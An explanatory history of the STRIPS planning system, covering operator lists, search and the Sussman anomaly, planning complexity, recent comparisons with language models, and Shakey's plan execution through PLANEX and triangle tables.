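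The resulting design separates theorem proving from search. The theorem prover is used only within one state at a time, for example to check whether an operator's precondition is true in it. A search in the style of GPS moves from state to state, outside the logic. Fikes had just finished REF-ARF, a problem solver with a similar division, in which one part built descriptions of states and another reasoned about them. Separating the two in the new design removed the first fault in Green's planner, and a convention about operators dealt with the second.

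### Preconditions and two lists

A STRIPS operator has a name with some blanks to fill in, a precondition and two lists. The **delete list** contains the statements that the operator removes from the world model, and the **add list** contains those that it makes true. These are the two operators that Fikes and Nilsson used to explain the system:

| | goto(m, n) | push(k, m, n) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The robot goes from m to n | The robot pushes object k from m to n |
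| Precondition | ATR(m) | AT(k, m) and ATR(m) |
| Delete list | ATR(m) | ATR(m), AT(k, m) |
| Add list | ATR(n) | AT(k, n), ATR(n) |

Anything not on the two lists stays the same. This rule, which the retrospective calls the "STRIPS assumption", replaces all the frame axioms. The operators contain no terms for states, because the program keeps a separate world model for each state it considers.

Suppose the robot is at a, the three boxes are at b, c and d, and the goal is to have all the boxes in one place. STRIPS found a plan with four steps, and a reader can check it with a pencil:

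| After | Robot | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ATR(a) | AT(BOX1, b) | AT(BOX2, c) | AT(BOX3, d) |
| goto(a, c) | ATR(c) | AT(BOX1, b) | AT(BOX2, c) | AT(BOX3, d) |
| push(BOX2, c, b) | ATR(b) | AT(BOX1, b) | AT(BOX2, b) | AT(BOX3, d) |
| goto(b, d) | ATR(d) | AT(BOX1, b) | AT(BOX2, b) | AT(BOX3, d) |
| push(BOX3, d, b) | ATR(b) | AT(BOX1, b) | AT(BOX2, b) | AT(BOX3, b) |

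For the first push, substituting BOX2 for k, c for m and b for n turns the precondition into "box 2 is at c and the robot is at c". Both statements are in the world model, so the operator applies. Applying it removes the statements on the delete list, ATR(c) and AT(BOX2, c), and adds those on the add list, AT(BOX2, b) and ATR(b). Boxes 1 and 3 are on neither list, so their statements stay in the model and no proof about them is needed.

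Fikes and Nilsson report that Green's planner could not solve this version of the problem, although it had solved a simpler one that needed only two actions. This is a single problem, and they were describing a rival to their own system, but it's easy to see where the extra work came from. In Green's notation, a proof that the four-step plan succeeds needs five steps to derive the effects of the actions and another ten to establish that some box has not moved.

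The STRIPS assumption also saved memory. A search may examine many states, and copying hundreds of statements for each one would have taken too much memory for the computers of 1971. STRIPS stored the initial world model once and recorded only how each later model differed from it. After the first push, the record holds two deletions, ATR(a) and AT(BOX2, c), and two additions, ATR(b) and AT(BOX2, b).

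### Valid on paper, wrong in the room

An operator describes an action, while a separate routine drives the motors. STRIPS checks its plans only against the descriptions. In one published example, it planned for the robot to climb onto a box and turn on a light, although the real robot could do neither. If a description is wrong, the plans that use it will be wrong too.

Suppose the programmer forgets to put ATR(m) in the precondition of push. The task with three boxes then has a two-step plan, push(BOX2, c, b) and push(BOX3, d, b). The plan is formally valid, since each box is where the operator requires it to be and all three end up at b. But the actual robot is still at a, so its first push meets no box. The error also corrupts the world model. The first push should delete the robot's old position, but it deletes ATR(c) when the model contains ATR(a), so the model afterwards places the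 robot at both a and b.

In the more realistic operators for the corridor, going somewhere, pushing a box and passing through a door all require the robot to be on the floor. This condition would be easy to omit, because it makes no difference if the robot never leaves the floor. But once there is an operator for climbing onto a box, a planner without the condition can have the robot climb onto a box to turn on the light and then drive off the top.

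An incomplete delete list can cause errors later in the plan. Suppose the programmer leaves AT(k, m) off the delete list of push, and the robot has to prop open two doors by having one box at c and another at e. Box 2 is already at c, so the planner can send the robot to c and have it push box 2 to e. Since nothing has deleted AT(BOX2, c), the world model now places box 2 at both doors. If the goal condition requires only "a box" at c and "a box" at e, the model satisfies it, even though the real box is no longer at c and the door there has swung shut.

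If the world model also contains the law that an object cannot be in two places, it now contradicts itself. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover could in principle prove that any goal has been reached. Nilsson and Fikes therefore planned to have STRIPS delete any statement containing an item on the delete list, even as part of a longer formula. They accepted that this would sometimes remove statements that were still true. That seems the right choice, since a missing fact may prevent the program from finding a plan, but a false one may lead to a plan that fails.

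Other omissions are harder to notice. When the robot goes from m to n, it usually ends up facing a different direction, but direction is not one of the blanks in goto(m, n). The delete list therefore needs an entry such as FACING($), where $ stands for any direction. Facts derived from other facts are also easy to miss. If boxes 1 and 2 stand side by side, the program may derive NEXTTO(B1, B2) from their positions and store it. Pushing box 1 away deletes its old position, but if the delete list mentions only positions, NEXTTO(B1, B2) remains. To handle this, Fikes and Nilsson chose a set of basic relations, such as AT, and stored with each derived statement the basic ones it depends on. If one of those is deleted, the program stops using the derived statement.

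McCarthy called the approach a rather naive solution. He agreed that dividing facts into basic and derived ones repairs it in simple cases, but doubted that anyone could make that division in larger areas of common sense. For example, a list attached to "go" cannot determine whether Pat's car and clothes go too when Pat goes from Palo Alto to Boston, because that depends on whether Pat is moving house or taking a trip.

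Even the plan for the three boxes has a gap of this kind, since it pushes box 2 to location b, where box 1 already stands. In the room, box 2 would stop short or shove box 1 aside, but the push action changes the position of only one object. Green had warned that a pushed object might strike another and move it. In the more realistic version of the task, Fikes and Nilsson had the robot push each box *next to* another. This avoids the clash in the description, but a collision on the way would still go unrecorded.

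In his foreword to the collection by Allen and colleagues, Nilsson names two problems besides the frame problem. The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that has to be true for an action to work, and the ramification problem is that nobody can list all its indirect effects. The STRIPS format solves neither. The programmer supplies finite lists of conditions and effects, and the planner treats them as complete.

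Fikes and Nilsson concede in their retrospective that their answer to the frame problem was "vague and flawed", and that years passed before Vladimir Lifschitz gave it a satisfactory formal basis. Logicians have since found several ways to state that things normally stay as they are, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved. But a better logic cannot supply a fact that the programmer left out. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's recorded position, but not that of the spoon inside the cup.

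## Finding a plan with STRIPS

Once a programmer has described the operators, the planner has to find a sequence of them that reaches the goal. Fikes and Nilsson used GPS's means-ends analysis for this search and had the theorem prover find the differences. They ruled out blind search because a robot may have many applicable operators at any moment.

### An unfinished proof as a difference

STRIPS uses unfinished proofs in place of the comparison routines and tables of connections that programmers wrote for GPS. If the theorem prover has not derived the goal condition from the current world model after a set amount of effort, STRIPS keeps the unfinished proof and treats it as the difference. The limit is necessary because no procedure for first-order logic can always detect that a proof does not exist.

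An operator is relevant if its add list would allow the proof to continue. Suppose the robot is at a and the goal is ATR(b), "the robot is at b". The prover cannot derive ATR(b) from ATR(a). STRIPS compares the missing statement with the add lists and picks out goto(m, n), which adds ATR(n). The prover then checks whether ATR(n) would really help, and finds that it completes the proof if n is b. This check also fills in one of the operator's blanks. The precondition of goto(m, b) is ATR(m), which becomes a subgoal, and the prover derives it from ATR(a) by setting m to a. STRIPS applies goto(a, b), and the goal is true. (Pushing something to b would bring the robot there too, since push also adds ATR(n), but Fikes and Nilsson follow up only goto in their examples.)

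For longer problems, STRIPS builds a search tree. Each node consists of a world model and a list of goals. STRIPS works on the first goal on the list, and the last is the main goal. Each goal before the last is the precondition of an operator that STRIPS has selected to help achieve the next goal on the list.

If the first goal is true in the node's world model, STRIPS removes it from the list and applies the operator that has it as a precondition, producing a new world model. If the first goal is false, STRIPS creates a new node with the same world model and puts the precondition of a relevant operator at the front of the list. The search ends when only the main goal is left and it is true. Selecting an operator therefore does not fix its place in the plan.

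When several nodes could be expanded next, STRIPS scores them by the number and estimated difficulty of their remaining goals, the cost of the operators applied so far and the complexity of the difference. It generates a node's successors one at a time, starting with the most promising, because each requires a lot of theorem proving.

### A plan with an open destination

In their 1970 note, Fikes and Nilsson worked through an example with a robot at location a, an object B at b and an object C at c. The goal is to have B at a fourth location, k, and C anywhere except c. The operators are goto and push.

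Half of this goal is negative, and no operator has "C is not at c" on its add list. But the world model includes a general law that an object in one place is not in another, so the prover can establish that C is not at c by showing that C is at some other place, y. Pushing C adds a statement of that form, so push is relevant.

| Node | Robot, B, C | Goals, current one first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
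| N0 | a, b, c | Main goal | False; pushing C somewhere and pushing B to k are both relevant |
| N1 | a, b, c | Robot where C is; main goal | False; going to c is relevant |
| N3 | a, b, c | Robot somewhere; robot where C is; main goal | True; applies goto(a, c) |
| N4 | c, b, c | Robot where C is; main goal | True; applies push(C, c, y) |
| N5 | y, b, y | Main goal | False; pushing B to k is relevant |
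| N6 | y, b, y | Robot where B is; main goal | True if y is b; applies push(B, b, k) |
| N7 | k, k, b | Main goal | True; plan complete |

The table leaves out node N2, which starts with B instead. The unfinished proof at N1 could also continue another way. The robot is at a, so the precondition would be true if C were at a as well. But getting C to a requires pushing it, which is the action that needs this precondition. Fikes and Nilsson assume that the program detects this circularity and drops the possibility.

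At N4, the plan pushes C from c to an unspecified location y. The resulting world model represents a family of states, one for each value of y. At N6, STRIPS tries to push B, which requires the robot to be at b. The robot is at y, so setting y to b meets this requirement without another step. The finished plan is goto(a, c), push(C, c, b), push(B, b, k).

Object C ends up at b only because the robot had to go there. The goal requires only that C not be at c. Leaving C at a, walking to b and pushing B to k would also satisfy the goal but take one more step. If STRIPS had started from N2, it would have moved B first and C last, and nothing in the problem would have determined where to put C. The plan also pushes C to b while B is still there, so it has the same gap as the plan for the three boxes.

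The trace shows the program's design rather than an actual run, since Fikes and Nilsson had not finished the program in 1970. The version they published in 1971 chose a value for every blank, including destinations, before applying an operator. They explained that year that open blanks complicate the rules for add and delete lists and needed further study. For example, if C is at y and a later operator deletes AT(C, b), the program cannot determine whether to delete C's position until y has a value.

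### The 1971 results

By 1971 a version of STRIPS was running, and Fikes and Nilsson reported three tasks in their corridor with four rooms.

| Task | Steps in plan | Total time | Time proving theorems | Nodes on path to solution | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | 6 | 113.1 s | 83.0 s | 13 | 21 |
| Push three boxes together | 4 | 66.0 s | 49.6 s | 9 | 9 |
| Go to a place in another room | 5 | 123.0 s | 104.9 s | 11 | 12 |

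In all three tasks, every operator that STRIPS applied during its search ended up in the plan, and in the second task it created no unnecessary nodes at all. Its designers attached little importance to the running times, because most of the program ran as slow interpreted code. The proportions are more informative. STRIPS spent between 73 and 85 percent of its time proving theorems about single states. The designers chose the three tasks themselves, and all were short, so the results give little indication of how the method would do on larger ones.

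The plan for turning on the light is longer than necessary. The switch is high on a wall, so the robot has to stand on a box to reach it. In the plan STRIPS found, the robot goes to box 1, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs back on and turns on the light. Fikes and Nilsson called this solution "nonoptimal" and attributed it to a search that tends to follow one line as far as possible before trying another.

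The operator descriptions suggest why the robot climbed the box twice. Turning on the light requires the robot to be on a box and that box to be next to the switch. STRIPS apparently dealt with the first condition first and had the robot climb up. But the robot can push a box only from the floor, so it had to climb down, push the box and climb up again. If STRIPS had dealt with the box's position first, the plan would have been two steps shorter.

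### The Sussman anomaly

Sometimes changing the order of the goals doesn't help. In the standard example, block C is on block A, and A and block B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The planner can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The puzzle is named after Sussman and comes from his 1973 doctoral dissertation, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, according to Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024). The dissertation presented HACKER, a program that built up a library of problem-solving procedures and improved with practice.

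The puzzle is tiny. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, encodes it with 12 possible facts and 18 operators, and the blocks can form only 13 arrangements. To move A from the table to B, for example, A must be on the table and both blocks must be clear. The move adds "A is on B" and deletes "A is on the table" and "B is clear". Blind search would solve the problem immediately, but a planner that completes one goal before starting the next runs into trouble either way:

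| Method | Moves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 5 |
| B on C first | B to C, B to table, C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 7 |
| Shortest plan | C to table, B to C, A to B | 3 |

If the planner first puts A on B, it cannot move B because A is on top of it. If it first puts B on C, it cannot move A because A is at the bottom of a tower of three. In both cases it has to take apart what it has just built.

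The shortest plan starts on one goal, switches to the other, and then returns to the first. It moves C to the table so that A can go onto B, but puts B onto C before moving A. With these operators, STRIPS cannot find this three-move plan however long it searches, because it applies an operator as soon as its precondition is true. Once C is off A, both A and B are clear, so STRIPS immediately moves A onto B. It can still reach the goal with extra moves, because it tests the main goal again after every completed subgoal.

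### Goal regression

One repair is to build the plan from its last action backward while keeping all the goals in view. This is **goal regression**, which Richard Waldinger, a colleague of Fikes and Nilsson at SRI, used for planning in the 1970s. Given a set of goals and a possible last action, the planner works out what must be true just before the action for all the goals to be true just after it. The rule is short:

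*conditions needed before = preconditions of the action + goals that the action does not add*

The rule applies only if the action deletes none of the goals. In the blocks puzzle, suppose the last action moves A from the table to B. It adds "A is on B", so that goal drops out. The action does not add "B is on C", so this must already be true beforehand, along with the action's own preconditions. Repeating the procedure gives the whole plan:

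| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| At the end | A on B, B on C |
| Before A moves from the table to B | B on C, A on table, A clear, B clear |
| Before B moves from the table to C | A on table, B on table, A clear, B clear, C clear |
| Before C moves from A to the table | A on table, B on table, C on A, B clear, C clear |

Everything in the bottom row is true in the initial state, so the search is over. Reading the actions from the bottom row upward gives the three-move plan.

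The method also exposes the wrong choice early. Suppose the planner tries moving B onto C as the last action. A must already be on B, because the action does not put it there, but B must also be clear, or it could not move. These conditions conflict because a block with another on top of it is not clear. A planner with this rule in its world model can reject the choice at once, whereas STRIPS detects the conflict only after moving the blocks in its world model.

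Regression still has to choose an order at every step. If parts of a problem don't affect one another, the planner may try many orders even though the choice between them makes no difference.

### Partly ordered plans

Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH, from the mid-1970s, avoided this by leaving the order of actions open. Such a planner searches through incomplete plans, adding actions and constraints, and orders two actions only when there is a reason to. To find these reasons, Austin Tate's planner NONLIN (1977) recorded what each action was for. Such a record is called a **causal link**, and it consists of an action that makes a condition true, the condition, and the later action that needs it. Any other action that deletes the condition threatens the link if it could come between the two linked actions. The planner removes the threat by putting that action before the first linked action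 or after the second.

For the blocks puzzle, a planner of this kind can proceed as follows:

1. It adds the action of moving B onto C. This action needs B to be clear, which is true in the initial state, so the planner records a causal link from the initial state to the move.
2. It adds the action of moving A onto B. This would leave B covered, which threatens the link from step 1. Nothing can come before the initial state, so A has to move after B does.
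3. Moving A requires A to be clear. The planner adds the action of moving C to the table and places it before the move of A.
4. Moving C requires C to be clear, which is also true initially. But the move of B onto C would cover it, so the planner puts the move of C before the move of B.

The order is now complete, with C first, then B and then A. The planner never had to decide which goal to finish first.

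The constraints allow only one order in this puzzle, but often they allow many. If the table held two separate copies of the puzzle, the six moves would have 20 valid orders. One partly ordered plan represents all 20, while a planner that works with complete sequences may generate and reject many of them separately when something else in the plan fails.

The method also reduces the number of choices. The planner picks any unsupported condition and considers only actions that would supply it. If the attempt fails, it doesn't have to go back and try a different condition first, because it must support all of them eventually. But it has more to check as the plan grows, since each new action may threaten any existing link.

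### How hard is planning?

Better methods cannot make planning easy in every case. Bylander studied a simplified version of STRIPS in which a state is a finite list of facts, each true or false, and operators contain no blanks or general laws. He showed that determining whether a plan exists in this version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

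Plans are hard to find partly because they can be extremely long. For example, a planner might start with a row of 30 switches, all off, and have the goal of turning them all on. It may turn on a switch only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those off again. This problem has only 30 operators, but the switches work as a binary counter, so the shortest plan has 2³⁰ − 1 steps, more than a billion.

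A computer can still find out whether such a plan exists without storing it. To test for a plan of a billion steps, it tries each possible state as the halfway point and checks whether the state can be reached in half a billion steps and the goal reached from there in another half a billion. It checks each half the same way. After about 30 halvings, only single steps are left to check, so it never has to remember more than a few dozen states. However, it may have to try an enormous number of combinations.

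Bylander showed that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE by translating computation into planning. He wrote three operators to imitate each step that a simple computer can take. A plan exists exactly when the computer would accept its input. Each operator needs at most two preconditions and two effects, so restricting operators to that size does not make planning easier in the worst case.

Other restrictions make planning easier. The table shows how hard it is to determine whether a plan exists. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. In a tractable case, the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

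| Restriction on the operators | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| One effect each | PSPACE-complete |
| Effects only add facts | NP-complete |
| Effects only add facts, and preconditions only require facts to be true | Tractable |
| One effect each, and preconditions only require facts to be true | Tractable |
| No preconditions | Tractable |

The last row is awkward for means-ends analysis because planning without preconditions was the only one of Bylander's three main tractable cases that he thought the method could easily solve. The method gets its subgoals from preconditions, so its best guarantee covers problems that don't use its most distinctive feature, the creation of subgoals.

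A slightly modified blocks world belongs to the case with one effect per operator and positive preconditions. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This method relies on a simple fact about blocks and finds the three-move plan for the Sussman anomaly without search, which a general method cannot guarantee. It does not always find the shortest plan, which is NP-hard to find in the blocks world.

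Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". They apply to every planner for this class of problems, but they concern only the worst case. A planner may still work well on the problems people give it, and Bylander cites other work of his showing that most problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS1 1* that the exact difficulty is still unknown when each operator is restricted to one precondition and one effect.

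### Ignoring the delete lists

Planning is tractable when operators only add facts, and this case helps solve harder problems. A planner can temporarily ignore the delete lists, find a plan for the simplified problem and use that plan's length to estimate the distance to the goal. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes this simplification as part of the design of HSP, FF and Fast Downward, three planners that use such estimates to guide a forward search through states.

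A planner that always takes the move with the lowest estimated distance to the goal finds the three-move plan for the Sussman anomaly. Of the three moves possible in the initial state, moving C to the table leaves an estimated distance of 2, while moving C onto B or B onto C leaves 3. Once C is on the table, moving B onto C leaves an estimate of 1. Moving A onto B leaves 2, because A must come off again before B can move.

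In other problems the estimate is too low. The two-room robot needs six steps to push three boxes across and return to room 1. Without delete lists, the robot remains "in room 1" even after it has gone to room 2, so the simplified plan leaves out the three walks back and the estimate is three. Finding the shortest simplified plan is NP-complete, so planners use approximations. HSP still spends about 80 percent of its running time computing them, close to the share STRIPS spent on proving theorems.

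Language models now compete with planners of this type on tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation that still describes actions by preconditions and effects. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including blocks worlds with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a separate program. In their updated 2026 results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The competition winners Scorpion Maidu and DecStar solved 234 and 227, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, a general-purpose planner that combines several heuristics, solved 204. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini's total fell to 231 and GPT-5's to 152, while the planners' results stayed the same. Gemini still recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so prior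 exposure may explain part of its score. In ordinary blocks worlds, it often unstacked everything first. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas the language models needed large clusters of processors. The planners also still lead decisively at finding shortest plans. Some researchers combine the two approaches. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a language model writes the estimating function for a conventional search, along with a machine-checked proof that the function never overestimates the distance to the goal.

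## Carrying out the plan and stopping

STRIPS made plans for Shakey, a mobile robot that Nilsson's group at SRI worked on from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had two driven wheels, a television camera, a range-finder, a bar for pushing things and seven touch sensors that its builders called cat whiskers. A radio link connected it to a stationary computer. The first complete version of Shakey, in 1969, planned with Green's theorem prover QA3. Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, wrote that one of QA3's faults was that it did not separate making a plan from carrying it out. In the second version, from 1971, STRIPS made the plan and another program, PLANEX, carried it out.

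### From operators to wheels

Each STRIPS operator had a matching action routine, a program that moved the robot. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, reprints the project's descriptions of these routines. The operator for pushing a box states only where the box and the robot end up. To get them there, the routine first plans a path around any obstacles and divides it into straight legs. On each leg, the robot drives to a spot behind the box and rolls forward until a whisker touches it. The robot then switches off the reflex that keeps it from moving while a whisker is touching something, and rolls the required distance.

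A push could go wrong in several ways. The box could slip off the bar, travel past its target or run into a wall. The lowest-level pushing routine dealt with this by going through a list of tests, starting again from the top after each push:

| Test | Response |
|---|---|
| The box is close enough to its target | Finish |
| The position of the box is too uncertain, perhaps because it slipped off the bar | Stop pushing |
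| The box is past its target | Stop pushing |
| The bar is pressing hard, so the box is against a wall | Record where the box is and stop pushing |
| A whisker is touching the box | Push it the remaining distance |

"Close enough" normally meant within one foot. Shakey couldn't have used a much smaller tolerance, because its estimate of its own heading could be wrong by 5 degrees even after it checked a landmark with the camera. An error of that size puts the robot almost a foot off course after it rolls ten feet.

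The routines recorded their findings in the world model instead of sending error messages to the programs that called them. The calling program then checked the model to see whether the job was done. To prevent endless repetition, a routine normally stopped when the same line of its table came up for a fourth time.

### The triangle table

After every action, PLANEX has to work out which step of the plan comes next. For this purpose, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson stored each plan in a **triangle table** (*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, 1972). Suppose the robot and boxes A and B are in room 1, and the goal is to have both boxes in room 2. The plan is to push A across, walk back and push B across.

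| | True at the start | Added by pushing A | Added by walking | Added by pushing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pushing A | **Robot in 1, A in 1** | | | |
| Before walking back | | **Robot in 2**, A in 2 | | |
| Before pushing B | **B in 1** | A in 2 | **Robot in 1** | |
| At the end | | **A in 2** | | Robot in 2, **B in 2** |

The first column lists the facts from the initial state that some step needs. Each of the other columns lists what one action adds, repeating each fact in every row until a later action deletes it. "Robot in 2" appears only once in the second column because walking back deletes it, while "A in 2" remains through the last row. Each row lists what its action needs, in bold, along with anything else earlier actions have added. In the last row, the bold entries are the facts that prove the goal.

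To start at a given step, PLANEX needs more than that step's own preconditions. Pushing B, for example, completes the task only if A is already in room 2, since no later step will put it there. PLANEX therefore checks the bold entries in a rectangle, which takes in the step's own row and all the rows below it, but only the columns to the left of the one for that step's action. These are the facts that the remaining steps need and won't supply themselves. Fikes and colleagues called the rectangle a **kernel**. The table above has four:

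| What must be true | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|
| A in 2, B in 2 | Stops |
| A in 2, B in 1, robot in 1 | Pushes B |
| A in 2, B in 1, robot in 2 | Walks to room 1 |
| A in 1, B in 1, robot in 1 | Pushes A |

PLANEX starts with the goal, at the top of this list, and works down until it finds a true kernel. It carries out the corresponding action and then starts again from the top. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, designed the search so that PLANEX never tests the same entry twice in one pass, because each test requires theorem proving. For instance, if "A in 2" is false, PLANEX can rule out the first three kernels at once.

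### Skipping, repeating and replanning

If all goes well, PLANEX carries out the three steps in order. If someone has moved A into room 2 before the robot starts, the second kernel is true, so PLANEX skips two steps and has the robot push B. If the first push fails and leaves the robot and both boxes in room 1, the fourth kernel is still true and PLANEX repeats the push.

Sometimes no kernel is true, for example when the robot loses A on the way and arrives in room 2 without it. PLANEX then calls STRIPS and gives it each kernel as a possible goal. Walking back to room 1 makes the fourth kernel true, so STRIPS needs to find only a one-step plan before the original plan can resume.

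The kernels guarantee that the rest of the plan will work if the actions have their expected effects, but they don't cover every easy situation. If someone moves B into room 2 while A is still in room 1, one push would complete the task. But no kernel is true, because the plan moves A first, so PLANEX needs a new plan. In this example, the four kernels cover five of the eight possible arrangements of the robot and the two boxes.

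Fikes illustrated all three responses with an imagined run in which the robot has to push three boxes together and its world model contains several errors. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into a box that is missing from the model, records it and tries again. It then finds that box 1 is not where it expected. A picture shows that the box is already next to box 2, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. Next, the robot reaches a door that should be open and finds it closed. STRIPS plans a detour for fetching box 3, and PLANEX then returns to the last step of the original plan.

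The same search can correct some of STRIPS's own mistakes. In the plan for turning on the light, the robot climbs onto a box and off again before pushing it to the switch. Under PLANEX, a robot that could climb would have skipped the first climb, because the conditions for the push are met as soon as it reaches the box.

Making a new plan after every action would have made most of this machinery unnecessary. Fikes and colleagues rejected that because it would take too much computation, which is understandable given that STRIPS took minutes to find a plan.

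### Macro-operators

The triangle table also let STRIPS reuse old plans. Suppose a plan takes Shakey from room 1 into room 2 and has it push a box back into room 1. Few later tasks will involve exactly these rooms and this box, so the program generalizes the plan before storing it. It replaces every name in the first column of the table with a separate blank, even where the same name occurs twice. It then repeats the proofs of the preconditions to determine which blanks must match.

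In this case, Shakey must enter the room that contains the box, but the proofs don't require the box to end up where Shakey started. The generalized plan is therefore to enter an adjacent room and push a box from there into any room next to that one. Fikes and colleagues called such a stored plan a **macro-operator** because STRIPS can use it as if it were a single operator.

A plan can be generalized too far. A plan for pushing two boxes to two places has a blank for each box, and if both blanks were filled with the same box, the table would put that box in two places at once. The program prevents this by making some entries conditional on the two boxes being different.

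PLANEX fills in the blanks that the goal determines, then works with the generalized plan. In one experiment, Shakey had to pass through a second room into a third and found a box blocking the door between them. The plan did not specify which room to pass through, so PLANEX filled in the blanks differently and sent the robot from the second room through a fourth to the third.

STRIPS can also use part of a macro-operator. It looks for a row that contains the facts it needs and drops every step that doesn't help produce them. Fikes and colleagues give an example in which a seven-step plan shrinks to three.

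They tested the method on five tasks in a world of seven rooms and eight doors, which took about 160 statements to describe. STRIPS attempted the tasks in order, once without macro-operators and once with those it had stored from earlier tasks. Times are in minutes and seconds, and the number of nodes measures the size of the search.

| Task | Time without | Time with | Nodes without | Nodes with |
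|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Push two boxes together and go to the next room | 3:05 | 3:05 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Do the same with other boxes, starting one room away | 9:42 | 3:54 | 33 | 9 |
| 3. Go through a second room and a closed door into a third | 7:03 | 6:34 | 22 | 14 |
| 4. Go to the next room and push three boxes together | 14:09 | 4:37 | 51 | 9 |
| 5. Pass through two rooms, opening a door, and push together two pairs of boxes in a fourth | Not solved | 9:13 | – | 14 |

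The first task took equally long with and without macro-operators because STRIPS had nothing stored yet. Macro-operators cut the time by 60 percent on the second task, only 7 percent on the third, and 67 percent on the fourth. On the fifth task, STRIPS built an 11-step plan by joining two stored plans. In a separate series of eight tasks, it worked up to a 19-step plan.

These conditions were favourable, because Fikes and colleagues chose the tasks to illustrate different uses of macro-operators and closed the doors to rooms that a task did not involve. They did not test how STRIPS would perform with a large store of mostly irrelevant plans. A larger store of theorems had earlier tripled the time the Logic Theorist needed for one proof. STRIPS deleted a stored plan if another contained all of it, which left only two plans after the five tasks. Fikes and colleagues also suggested discarding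 plans that STRIPS rarely used, but had not tried it.

A blog post announces a 2026 conference paper that combines this kind of generalization with goal regression to learn rules for choosing actions. The post, which borrows the title of the 1972 paper *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, claims better results than the current state of the art in planning, but it is openly an advertisement for the new paper.

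### When activity ends

Before every action, PLANEX tests whether it can prove the goal condition from the current world model. It stops as soon as it can, even if there are steps left in the plan or the robot has not yet moved. The algorithm that Fikes published then returns "success" and ends, and the robot has nothing to do until someone gives it another problem. Once boxes A and B are in room 2, it doesn't go back for box C or check later whether A and B are still there.

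The test applies to the world model, which may be wrong. If the model places box B in room 2 when it is stuck in the doorway, PLANEX stops too early. If B has arrived but the model still places it in room 1, the robot keeps working. The test also ignores any entry in the last row that the goal doesn't need. "Robot in 2" is not in bold, so the robot's final location doesn't affect the test.

PLANEX can repeat a step that fails. The action routines limit their own repetitions, but Fikes's algorithm sets no limit on PLANEX's. If a push kept failing without changing the world model, the same kernel would remain true and PLANEX would repeat the push indefinitely.

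### Goals that have to stay true

"Have box B in room 2" is an achievement goal, which the robot completes if the condition is true at one moment. A **maintenance goal**, such as "keep box B in room 2 until Friday", requires the condition to stay true throughout a period. The robot fails if the condition is false at any moment in that period, and it can't complete the goal before the period ends. If the period is endless, the task never finishes.

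Suppose a janitor takes B back to room 1 an hour after PLANEX has stopped. The robot has already reached its achievement goal, so it has no reason to respond. For a maintenance goal, PLANEX would have to keep checking its kernels instead of stopping. With the robot and A still in room 2, PLANEX would find the third kernel true, send the robot back to room 1 and have it push B across again. B would still have spent some time in the wrong room. To prevent that, the robot would have to act before the janitor did, for example by shutting the door.

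A maintenance goal is still a condition, not a quantity to maximize. But a robot with such a goal can't finish early, so the argument that a machine with a limited goal is safe because it will stop does not apply in the same way.

PLANEX protects some conditions while it carries out a plan, but only until it reports success. If the janitor returns A to room 1 just as the robot gets there to fetch B, and the world model records the change, the fourth kernel becomes true and PLANEX starts again by pushing A.

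The difference between reaching a goal and maintaining it hardly mattered for the problems STRIPS was built to solve. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described the field's work up to then as planning for single robots with single goals in static environments. In a static environment, a box stays where the robot leaves it, so the goal remains true after the robot stops.

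## Choosing among plans that reach the goal

The STRIPS plan in which the robot climbs onto the box twice meets the goal condition as well as the shorter plan would have, because both end with the light on. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) describes this as a general gap in goal conditions, which don't help a planner choose between two plans that both succeed or decide what to do when no plan can.

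Programmers usually filled the gap with scores they devised themselves, as Fikes and Nilsson did when they had STRIPS count the cost of operators during its search. Wellman and Doyle objected that nobody had explained what such scores stood for, so nobody could check whether they led to good choices. They wanted to define goals in terms of decision theory, which starts from an agent's preferences among outcomes and defines a choice as rational if the agent prefers no available alternative to it.

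### Success as a probability

The simplest way to connect the two is the utility function mentioned earlier, which is 1 when the goal condition is true and 0 otherwise. If a plan reaches the goal with probability p, then

*expected utility = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p*

An agent with this utility function should choose the plan that is most likely to succeed. The same is true if the utilities of success and failure are h and l instead of 1 and 0, as long as h is greater than l, because a plan that succeeds with probability p has expected utility l + p(h − l), which rises with p.

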